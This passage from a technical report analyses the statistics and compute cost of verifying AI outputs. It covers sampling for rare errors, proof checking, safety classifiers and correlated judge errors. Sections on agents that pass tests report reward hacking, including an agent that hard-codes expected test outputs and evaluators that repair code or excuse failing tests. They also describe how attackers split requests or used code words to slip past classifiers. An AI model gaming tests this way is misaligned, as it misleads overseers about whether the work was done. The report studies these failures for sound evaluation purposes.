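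This is consistent with Hald because two false claims are 20% of a short document but only 2.5% of a long one, so the reviewer of the long document is looking for a much lower error rate. When Bańka and Chudziak let the number of false claims grow with the document, five checks lost much less of their value. Their experiments used claims with known labels and a perfect checker, so they test the arithmetic of sampling but provide little evidence about how errors are spread through real AI-written reports.

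### Rare errors need large samples

If an operator checks n independent outputs and finds nothing wrong, an error rate of p remains plausible unless (1 − p)ⁿ is small. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the operator needs

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p

To rule out an error rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence, a checker must review 299 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors. Ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995 outputs, and ruling out 0.01% takes 29,956. At $20 a check, these samples cost about $6,000, $60,000 and $600,000. If one output in the sample is wrong, ruling out 1% takes 473 checks instead of 299.

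The system's error rate also has to be well below the limit for it to be likely to pass. A system with an error rate of 0.5% would produce 299 correct outputs in a row only 22% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, its error rate would have to be about one in 2,800.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same mathematics to safety tests, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. One public test, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If none of them produces harmful output, the odds that the model's harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. Such a test can therefore give good evidence about common failures but almost none about very rare ones.

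Rare errors still matter when a model is used heavily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a deployed model often receives orders of magnitude more queries than its developers tested. Even if a check of 2,995 outputs finds no errors, the error rate could still be just under 0.1%, which would mean nearly 1,000 wrong outputs in a million.

Developers can estimate rare failure rates from fewer labelled outputs than plain counting requires. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimated rates down to about one in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labelled outputs, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method requires detailed access to the model before and after its safety training, which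 ordinary customers don't have.

### Batches of AI outputs

In a factory, a batch is a set of items made under the same conditions. The closest equivalent for an AI system is a set of outputs from one version of the model, with the same instructions and tools, on one kind of task. If the team mixes several kinds of task in a batch, the sample measures only the average error rate across them. A kind of task that makes up 2% of the batch has a 13% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100. When errors on that kind of task are serious, the team should sample it separately.

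Errors that come in clusters are a bigger problem, because the formulas above count every output as independent evidence. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of outputs per cluster and ρ is the correlation between outputs in the same cluster. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the number of independent outputs they are worth. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 2,400 AI answers by putting each of 120 prompts to four models five times. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones. As a rough guide, an operator with data like that would need some 1,760 clean outputs to match 299 independent ones. Checking one answer to each of 299 different prompts would be far cheaper.

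The design effect is hard to guess in advance. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of models on a benchmark with 14 subject areas. The median design effect was 1.88, but for one pair it was 31.5, because the difference between those two models was concentrated in a few subjects. Correcting for clusters is also difficult with small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several ways of calculating error bars when groups of questions share a passage of text, and only a Bayesian model that represented the groups was accurate at every sample size. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that many benchmarks draw on only two to ten sources, which is too few for the standard corrections. An operator who samples hundreds of code changes from three repositories has the same problem.

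Clustering can make mistakes easier to find, since a handful of checks will reveal a mistake that affects a whole batch, such as a misread instruction. But when the mistakes are in only a few clusters, a small sample is likely to miss them, so the operator needs a large one.

### When the model changes

After a model update, the system is something like a new supplier, and its old record no longer applies. Updates usually improve average accuracy, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that they can also make the system get individual answers wrong that it used to get right, and that no single warning sign predicted which ones across six benchmarks. An update may also affect the checker. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which used language models to judge relevance, Llama 3.1 got 6.7%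 of the judgments wrong that Llama 3 had got right.

Operators don't always know that something has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a security-related one the next, with no announced update. This was one case in a small manual study, and randomness in the model's output could also explain it.

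*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of test cases and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. Rerunning the same cases is a good way to notice a change, but the cases are hand-picked, so the results don't estimate the error rate in current use. The operator needs a fresh random sample of outputs to estimate that rate.

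Catching unannounced changes requires random checks that never stop entirely, and checking a larger share of outputs limits the damage before anyone notices. Suppose the error rate jumps to 10% and the team investigates after finding three errors. If it checks 5% of outputs, it will find the third error after about 600 outputs on average, and 57 other errors will have gone through unchecked. If it checks 20%, it will find the third error after about 150 outputs, and 12 others will have gone through.

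*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) simulates a similar choice for a company that releases changes to an AI system based on automated evaluations and audits a random share of those releases. At some point the evaluation scores stop tracking real results. With 40% of releases audited, a sequential alarm detected this break in 96% of simulations, while a monitor that relied on the company's existing experiments detected it in only 1.7%. The paper doesn't settle the best audit rate, but companies that release more often can audit a smaller share and still get enough results to reveal a problem.

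## What a check costs compared with the work it checks

How much compute a check takes, compared with the work it checks, depends on how much of the producer's search the checker has to repeat. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order needs 23 divisions to find the answer, 83 × 97, but checking it takes one multiplication.

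Now suppose the producer reports that 8,053 is prime. Establishing this by the same method takes 24 divisions, one for each prime up to 89. Unlike a pair of factors, a bare verdict of "prime" comes with no evidence, so a checker who receives only the verdict has to repeat all 24. Exposing a false verdict can also take a lot of work. If the producer had called 8,051 prime, the checker could refute that immediately with the factors, but would first have to find them.

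Code usually falls between these cases. Writing a correct change often takes a broad search, as Trębacz and colleagues point out, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes only a few well-aimed guesses about where it might fail. A reviewer who finds a serious failure can stop, but one who finds nothing has to decide how long to keep looking.

Some evidence suggests that looking for specific errors is a good use of a checker's tokens. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares two ways for a language model to check a solution. In one, the model gives up to 64 overall verdicts and the majority decides. In the other, it proposes specific errors and then tests whether each is real. At every budget shown, from about 30,000 to 128,000 tokens per solution, looking for specific errors caught at least as many wrong solutions as majority voting did under the same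 limit on false rejections.

Checking an output can take far more time or money than producing it. A model can propose a new drug molecule in minutes, but a laboratory may need weeks to test it. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, shows that in such cases the number of candidates a laboratory can check limits the rate of discovery. For example, if a candidate costs $1 to generate and $99 to check, $1,000 pays for ten. Halving the cost of checking nearly doubles that number, while halving the cost of generation leaves it almost unchanged. *NOVA* offers no general formula for dividing the budget, because the best split depends on how the checker's accuracy improves with compute and on what checks cost in the field.

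### What different checks cost and establish

The table lists common automated checks, roughly from the cheapest to run to the most expensive.

| Kind of check | Main cost | What acceptance establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Small scoring model | From almost nothing to about a quarter of the cost of production | The output resembles examples labelled acceptable |
| Existing test suite | Processor time | The code gives the expected results on the tested inputs |
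| Formal proof checker | Processor time, once someone has written a formal proof | The theorem, as formally stated, follows from the axioms |
| Language-model judge | Often tens of thousands of tokens for a long output | A model read the output and judged it acceptable |
| Agent that writes tests or runs the code | Hundreds of thousands of tokens or more | The code worked in the cases the agent tried |

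A formal proof establishes more than any other kind of check and takes little compute to verify, but few outputs come with one. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three requirements for a checker: its verdicts track the truth, it uses far less compute than production, and a producer trained against it can't learn to fool it. The paper finds that checkers meet all three only where formal rules settle the answer, as in proof checking, program execution and games.

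The compute a check uses per output also depends on how many outputs share the check. *LatentSift* (2026) studies systems that choose among 16 attempts at a programming task. In one of them, a model that reads an attempt without running the code uses 22,900 tokens on average, and a model that writes new tests uses 244,300. One set of tests serves all 16 attempts, so writing the tests takes about 15,300 tokens per attempt, fewer than reading an attempt does.

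*Veritas* (2026), a system that writes checkers for agents' tasks, used about 1.7 million input tokens and 43,000 output tokens per task on one benchmark. With more than 93% of the input coming from a cache, this would cost about $3 per task at the Fable 5.2 prices used earlier.

Checking work with a model as large as the one that produced it can cost more than producing it. In a trial described in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), checking every step of a coding agent's work raised the total cost to 2.32 times the baseline, largely because the agent's own large model did the scoring.

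### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI's study of its code reviewer is good evidence that checking can take much less compute than production. The reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the tokens the producer used. How far this result extends depends on what the reviewer was looking for and how OpenAI measured the reviewer's success.

OpenAI's formula for deciding whether the reviewer should comment, given earlier, implies a minimum level of confidence. Let q be the probability that a comment is correct, S the saving if it is, V the cost of verifying it and F the damage from a false alarm. The comment is worth making if

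q > (V + F)/(S + F)

If, for example, V is $10 and F is $30, a comment about a $1,000 bug is worth making if it has a 4% chance of being right. For a $50 bug, the chance has to be at least 50%. A comment about a $5 typo is not worth making even if it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about typos in a personal notebook.

Most earlier automated reviewers were given only the changed lines and perhaps some of the surrounding code. This is fast, but it misses problems in how a change interacts with the rest of the program. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, the model found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results further. The more limited reviews used less compute, but their extra false alarms took up engineers' time.

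In practice, authors edited the code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes, compared with 46% for changes that Codex had written on its own. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer is about as effective on AI-written code. The edit rate is a rough measure, because an author can ignore a correct comment or make an unnecessary edit to satisfy a wrong one.

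The difference is clearer in the experiment on token budgets, where the reviewer found more of the known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code. Its performance on Codex's code also fell faster as the budget shrank. A budget that is enough to review people's work may therefore be too small to review an agent's.

All the bugs in this experiment came from an earlier reviewer's findings, so the results don't show how many bugs both reviewers would miss. If the earlier reviewer had found half of all serious bugs, a new reviewer that caught 90% of those could catch anywhere from 45% to 95% of all serious bugs. The study supports the claim that a reviewer can find many bugs with little compute, but it doesn't provide the value of d for the cost formula.

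### Agents that pass the tests

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, argues that for coding agents, reliably verifying a complicated candidate solution is now harder than producing one, the reverse of the usual relationship. Checkers can measure only an approximation of what the user wants, and users often can't describe that fully until a bad result reveals what they left out. Training makes this worse, because a model rewarded for satisfying the checker learns to exploit the gap between what the checker measures and what the user wants.

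The Qwen team thinks no current checker can run on few resources while being both faithful to the user's intent and hard to exploit. Tests need few resources and are fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of the intent. Language-model judges cover more of it, but a stronger producer can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful to the intent and hard to exploit, but they can't review enough outputs.

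One of the team's experiments trained a coding model to pass tests. A monitor read the log of each attempt and penalised shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online. These are averages over three benchmarks:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

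An operator who looked only at the test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. But the same kind of monitor determined both the training penalty and the final score, so any shortcut it failed to detect would count as a legitimate success.

The team also built an agent to evaluate whole programs written from a description. It inspects the code, runs its own tests and gives each program a score. The team compared these scores with results from existing test suites on 104 tasks, with up to four programs per task. The agent picked the best program 70.4% of the time using Claude Opus 4.7 and 54.5% of the time using DeepSeek V4 Pro. Picking at random from four programs would succeed about a quarter of the time.

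The evaluator's instructions made a large difference. With early versions, the evaluator sometimes repaired the code it was supposed to judge or explained away failing tests. Better instructions raised the success rate from 57.9% to 67.4% for one Qwen model, but adding still more rules lowered it to 59.6%. All these figures show that checking a large program well is hard, but they measure only accuracy, so we can't tell from them whether a check uses more compute than writing the program.

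*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading a passing test suite can be. It gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data-format reader to an operating-system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests of individual features. Hidden tests then combined those features as a real user would, without requiring anything beyond the specification.

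Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features worked separately but not together. In a more extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler instead stored the expected outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. This scored 97% on the visible tests and zero on the hidden ones. The search procedure had already produced a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but it selected the table for its higher visible score.

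The gap tended to grow with program size. For every tenfold increase in code, it grew by 28 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or 27 according to the main text, which gives the figure for the 90th percentile of runs. The increase therefore describes the worst cases rather than typical ones. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but deliberate exploits were rare, and much of the gap came from programs whose parts didn't fit together.

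### Specification and intent

The OpenAI and Qwen findings are compatible because their checkers do different tasks. OpenAI's reviewer looks for bugs in a change to an existing program. The surrounding code largely determines what counts as correct, and the reviewer can leave out uncertain findings. Qwen's evaluator has to judge whether an entire new program meets a short description, including in cases the description doesn't cover.

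Checking an output against a fixed specification can take little compute because people have already decided what they want. The compute used to run a test doesn't include that work, and the test can't find mistakes in the specification itself. Suppose 15% of outputs violate the specification and another 5% satisfy it but aren't what the user meant, so 20% are wrong in total. Tests that catch 95% of the violations would catch about 71% of the wrong outputs. Even perfect tests of the same specification would catch only 75%.

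Tests that cover more of the intended behavior can help. On *SpecBench*'s database task, visible tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9. But adding tests widened the gap by 25 points on the compiler task and changed it little on several others. Someone also has to check that the tests match the instructions. In *The Verification Horizon*, the best version of an agent built for this found 87% of the well-matched cases in a human-labelled set, and 76% of the cases it approved were well matched. The agent averaged 27 steps per task.

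Users know best what they meant, but they seldom say whether the output was right. The Qwen team analysed more than 500,000 rounds of conversation between software engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding initial requests, 20.0% of the engineers' messages expressed dissatisfaction, 3.5% expressed approval and 76.6% expressed neither. An engineer who moves on to the next request may be satisfied or may have missed a mistake.

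### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the clearest examples of checks that take little compute. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and a program can check every step of a Lean proof without any information about how the producer found the proof.

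In August 2026 Claude completed the first full Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that this took 11 days and about six billion output tokens, and produced 13 million lines of code. The model was internal, but at Fable 5.2's price those tokens would cost $240,000. According to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), checking the proof ran out of memory on a personal machine but succeeded on one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even if such a machine cost $10 an hour and needed a week, the check would cost $1,680, less than 1% of the cost of the tokens.

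Checking takes this little compute only after the producer has written the proof, which can take substantial extra work for software. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues had models write short functions and then try to prove them correct in Lean. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 142 functions that passed the tests on one benchmark, but after 50 attempts it had neither proved nor disproved the correctness of 113 of them. Later models are much better at formal proof, as the Fermat result shows, but the comparison should still include the compute used to write the proof. In return, a proof covers every input, whereas 1,000 random tests have a 90% chance of missing a bug that affects one input in 10,000.

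Someone must also confirm that the formal statement means what people think it does. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof. For the real theorem, a program confirmed that Claude's statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Other statements take much longer to check. The classification of finite simple groups, which another company's system has proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

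OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows why it matters to check what Lean code states. Its models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Xena counts 290 results with Lean code, but in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. A reader who took the Lean code as proof of the main result would be wrong about 13% of the time.

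A Lean proof can also establish a theorem without confirming the argument in the accompanying paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to its written one. Lean checks only the formal proof, so readers who want to rely on the written argument need a separate check that the two match.

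The checking software can contain bugs too. Lean relies on a small core program called the kernel, and researchers found several bugs in it and in similar checkers in 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a new checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Running a proof through several independent checkers adds little work, because nobody has to write the proof again.

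### Screening every output

Checks without formal proof can also be cheap if they test every output for one narrow problem. Anthropic uses classifiers, small models that sort text into categories, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The original system added 23% to the cost of running the model, making checking about 19% of the total. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) calculates this overhead from token counts and Anthropic's list prices, so the figure measures money rather than the arithmetic performed.

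Attackers got past that system by hiding requests in pieces of text or by having the model answer in code words. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a classifier that reads each reply together with the user's request. It was harder to fool but used about 50% more compute than the original system. They then added a smaller classifier that screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. Together with other improvements, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4. Much of that saving came from updating the larger classifier and its software, which alone was enough to cut compute threefold.

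The final version starts with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model already computes while writing its reply. This version uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the classifier that read every exchange in full. If the original overhead of 23% is still a fair baseline, the overhead is now below 1%. The system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attacker found a single method that drew detailed answers to all the target questions.

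Google uses a similar arrangement for Gemini. According to *Exstill* (2026), a probe there sends about 8% of traffic to a larger model, and the combination is more accurate than the larger model alone while using a small fraction of the compute. These systems are limited because the larger model doesn't check what the probe lets through. If the probe catches 95% of harmful outputs and the larger model confirms 90% of those, the system catches 85.5% overall, and a better second stage could raise that to at most 95%.

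Checking for broader problems takes more compute. OpenAI monitors its Astra model for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers or users intend, whenever outside customers have it use tools. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI describes the compute used for this monitoring as significant, but gives no figure.

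## How checker errors limit the return on more checking

When a check takes little compute, the operator can easily use it more, either by making many attempts at a task and keeping one that passes or by asking several checkers about each attempt. Both methods can help a lot at first, but checkers' mistakes limit the gains from either, whatever the budget.

### The ceiling on repeated attempts

Take a producer that gets a hard task right 30% of the time, and a checker that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. (In the notation used so far, p = 0.7, r = 0.1 and d = 0.9.) The operator makes N attempts, discards the ones the checker rejects and picks one of the others at random. If the checker rejects them all, the task counts as a failure. In symbols, the success formula given earlier from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* is

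(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here a is the probability that an attempt is correct and the checker accepts it, which equals (1 − p)(1 − r). The probability that the checker accepts an attempt, whether or not it is correct, is s, which equals a + p(1 − d). Only the second factor grows with N, so the precision ceiling is a/s. In this example a is 0.27 and s is 0.34, so the ceiling is 79%.

The table compares this checker with one that accepts half as many wrong attempts. Coverage, the probability that at least one attempt is correct, is what a perfect checker would achieve.

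| Attempts | Coverage | Success if the checker accepts 10% of wrong attempts | Success if it accepts 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | 76% | 64% | 68% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 79% | 88% |
| No limit | 100% | 79% | 89% |

The best use of extra money depends on how many attempts the operator already makes. At four attempts, making four more raises success by 12 points, while halving false acceptances raises it by less than 4. At 16 attempts, making 16 more raises success by a tenth of a point, while halving false acceptances raises it by 9 points.

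The formula reasonably assumes that attempts at one task are independent, but using a single value of p also assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on one set of competition mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* therefore averages the formula over tasks of different difficulty.

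Many systems pick the attempt with the highest score instead of a random accepted one. The ceiling is then the share of correct answers among the top-scoring attempts, which can be higher or lower than a/s. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, choosing by a score that combined many checkers gave the right answer 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when choosing by language-model judges' verdicts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, choosing by the same score was right only about 43% of the time, less often than a single call to a judge.

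### When a wrong answer is worse than none

More attempts also raise the chance of ending up with a wrong answer, from 7% after one attempt to 21% after 16 in the example above. The chance of ending up with no answer falls from 66% to about 0.1% over the same range, but having no answer may be much less harmful than having a wrong one.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues that checker errors limit the accuracy a model can reach through repeated attempts. In the study, models wrote short Python programs for the HumanEval benchmark. The benchmark's original tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of tests showed which programs were actually correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For some weak models, the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's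 first attempts, so no number of attempts would let those models catch up.

Stroebl and colleagues then scored a correct answer as a gain of 1, no answer as 0 and a wrong answer as a loss of up to 8, and subtracted nothing for extra attempts. With a loss of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, and with a large enough loss it was zero.

Even if attempts used no compute, only a limited number would be worth making, because tasks differ in difficulty. The success formula alone doesn't explain this limit. If every task were equally hard, an accepted attempt would be just as likely to be correct on the hundredth try as on the first, so it would be worth making attempts either forever or not at all. But easy tasks tend to pass early, so the tasks still without an accepted attempt are mostly hard.

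Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B. It solves 58% of tasks easily, with an 87% chance per attempt, and has only a 13% chance on the others. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. From these values we can calculate how quickly an accepted answer becomes less trustworthy:

| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard, if all earlier attempts failed the tests | Chance that the attempt is correct, if it passes |
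|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 84% |
| Second | 83% | 58% |
| Third | 97% | 42% |

If a wrong answer does C times as much harm as a right one does good, an attempt is worth making when its value in the last column is above C/(1 + C). That means making two attempts when C is 1, one when C is 4 and none when C is 10.

The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and the programs were short. The best number of attempts also varied a lot. For the Code Llama models, the reliability of accepted answers fell only slowly as attempts increased, so many more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm. The argument also doesn't apply to a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, which should be true of a sound proof checker.

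### Voting among checkers

The operator can have several checkers judge each attempt and follow the majority, instead of making more attempts. If the checkers' errors were independent and each checker was right more than half the time, a large panel would almost never be wrong. But checkers often accept the same wrong answers, and a majority vote can then be less accurate than a single checker.

Let F₁ be the share of wrong answers that one call accepts, and Fₖ the share that a majority of k calls accepts. Let T₁ and Tₖ be the same shares for correct answers. Voting lowers the precision ceiling exactly when

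Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

Voting does harm when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* illustrates this with a case in which 60% of wrong answers are persuasive. Each call accepts a persuasive answer with probability 75% and any other wrong answer with probability 5%, so one call accepts 47% of wrong answers. A very large panel accepts 60% of wrong answers, because it accepts all the persuasive ones and none of the others. Suppose every call accepts the same 90% of correct answers, so voting doesn't change how many of them are accepted. If 40% of attempts are correct, voting then lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%.

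Voting can help even when it increases false acceptances. If each call instead accepts any correct answer with probability 60%, a large panel accepts nearly all of them. The ceiling then rises from 46% to 53%, even though the panel still accepts more wrong answers than a single call does.

Both outcomes occur with real judges. The paper used published verdicts from eight language models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model, and compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority of nine such calls:

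| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptance of wrong answers | up 5% | down 25% |
| Change in acceptance of correct answers | up 3% | up 7% |
| Share of tasks where nine calls change the ceiling as shown | lower on 61% | higher on 86% |
| Change in success | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2, +3.3 and +4.8 points at 4, 16 and 64 attempts |

On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so adding more judges did not help. The gains on GPQA are measured with the number of attempts held fixed. Nine checking calls use nine times as much checking compute as one, and the same paper includes a planner that weighs extra calls against more attempts.

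### Requiring every check to pass

A stricter rule is to accept an output only if every check passes it. The earlier table of break-even stakes for repeated checks used this rule and assumed independent errors. Han (2026) drops the independence assumption in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. Wrong outputs that pass one check are disproportionately ones the checker tends to miss, so the errors left for each further check are harder to catch.

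In one of Han's examples, half of all outputs are correct, and each check catches 70% of wrong outputs and never rejects a correct one. If the checks' errors were independent, 99.8% of the outputs that pass five checks would be correct. If two verdicts on the same wrong output have a correlation of 0.3, only 95.3% are correct, or about 20 times as many errors. With the same correlation, ten checks raise this only to 98.2%.

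Some errors may fool a checker every time. To see how much this matters, return to the earlier illustration, in which 5% of outputs are wrong and a 50-cent check catches 80% of those. Suppose that half of the errors it misses are ones it would always miss. The stakes needed to justify each check become:

| Check | Pays when L is above, with independent errors | Pays when L is above, if half of the missed errors are permanent |
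|---|---|---|
| First | $18 | $18 |
| Second | $85 | $153 |
| Third | $403 | $1,310 |
| Fourth | $1,910 | $11,200 |

If each wrong output that gets through costs $2,000, the operator should now stop after three checks instead of four. Of 10,000 outputs, 50 have errors that this checker will never catch, and they cost $100,000. More calls to the same checker would not reduce that cost, but a different checker that caught one in ten of them would save $10,000.

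Correlated errors can also justify more checks. If every error can be caught but some are very hard to catch, removing the hard ones takes many checks, which may be worthwhile when the stakes are high. Han shows that the best number of checks then grows as a power of the stakes instead of their logarithm. With the values in the example above, a tenfold rise in the stakes eventually multiplies that number by about 2.4.

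False rejections can cluster too, for instance on code that is valid but unusual. If correct outputs are less likely than wrong ones to pass nearly every time, repeated checks eventually remove correct outputs faster than wrong ones. Han gives a case where the checker accepts 67% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones on average, yet too many checks leave mostly wrong outputs. Han tested this theory on simulated data, so the results show that correlated errors can cause this problem, but not how often they do in real checkers.

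### How far different models share errors

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that using checkers from several developers helps only a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong option. This was more common between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

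*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The design effect, used earlier for clustered samples, is 1 + 8 × 0.39, or about 4.1, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Five judges were already worth 2.0, and adding more similar judges could never raise the total above 2.6.

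The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas nine equally accurate judges with independent errors would have reached about 94%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be debatable, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct and included many items on which people disagreed. But the panel was no more useful when the judges had to choose the better of two answers.

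*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) covers 67 models from 21 providers, including the newest in these measurements, such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%, so no method that picks one of their answers can be right on more than 94.8% of those problems. The correlations between pairs of models predict that all of them would fail on only about 2% of problems. Pairwise correlations can therefore underestimate how often a whole pool of models fails together, though with only 17 such failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

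Models from different families do share slightly fewer errors. On a mix of benchmarks, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. Whether such a difference matters depends on how accurate the checkers are. If two checkers accept shares f₁ and f₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

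*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study 15 open models that judged whether statements were true. With one way of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, joint false acceptances rose slightly.

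Under this formula, making one checker more accurate can help as much as making the checkers more diverse. If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering one checker's false acceptance rate from 20% to 15% has almost exactly the same effect.

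Choosing a panel by how differently its models produce text may work better than choosing it by developer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated this difference for 38 models by measuring how well their ordinary responses compress together. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than groups of similar ability. The gain is modest, but the measure requires no labelled answers.

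Having a model check its own work is riskier than having a different model check it. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers. The models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. All six were also more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, even after allowing for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because the model repeated the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time.

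Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. When the model's two answers differed, they asked it to look for the visual detail that would decide between them, without showing it either answer. This overturned 24% of the false acceptances and 12% of the correct acceptances. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the accepted answers were wrong and on how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one.

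### Better producers make errors that are harder to catch

The catch rate depends on the producer as well as the checker. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compares 17 models on HumanEval, again with the original tests as the checker. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model from 2023, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o, from 2024. Across all 17 models, the false-acceptance rate correlated strongly with ability.

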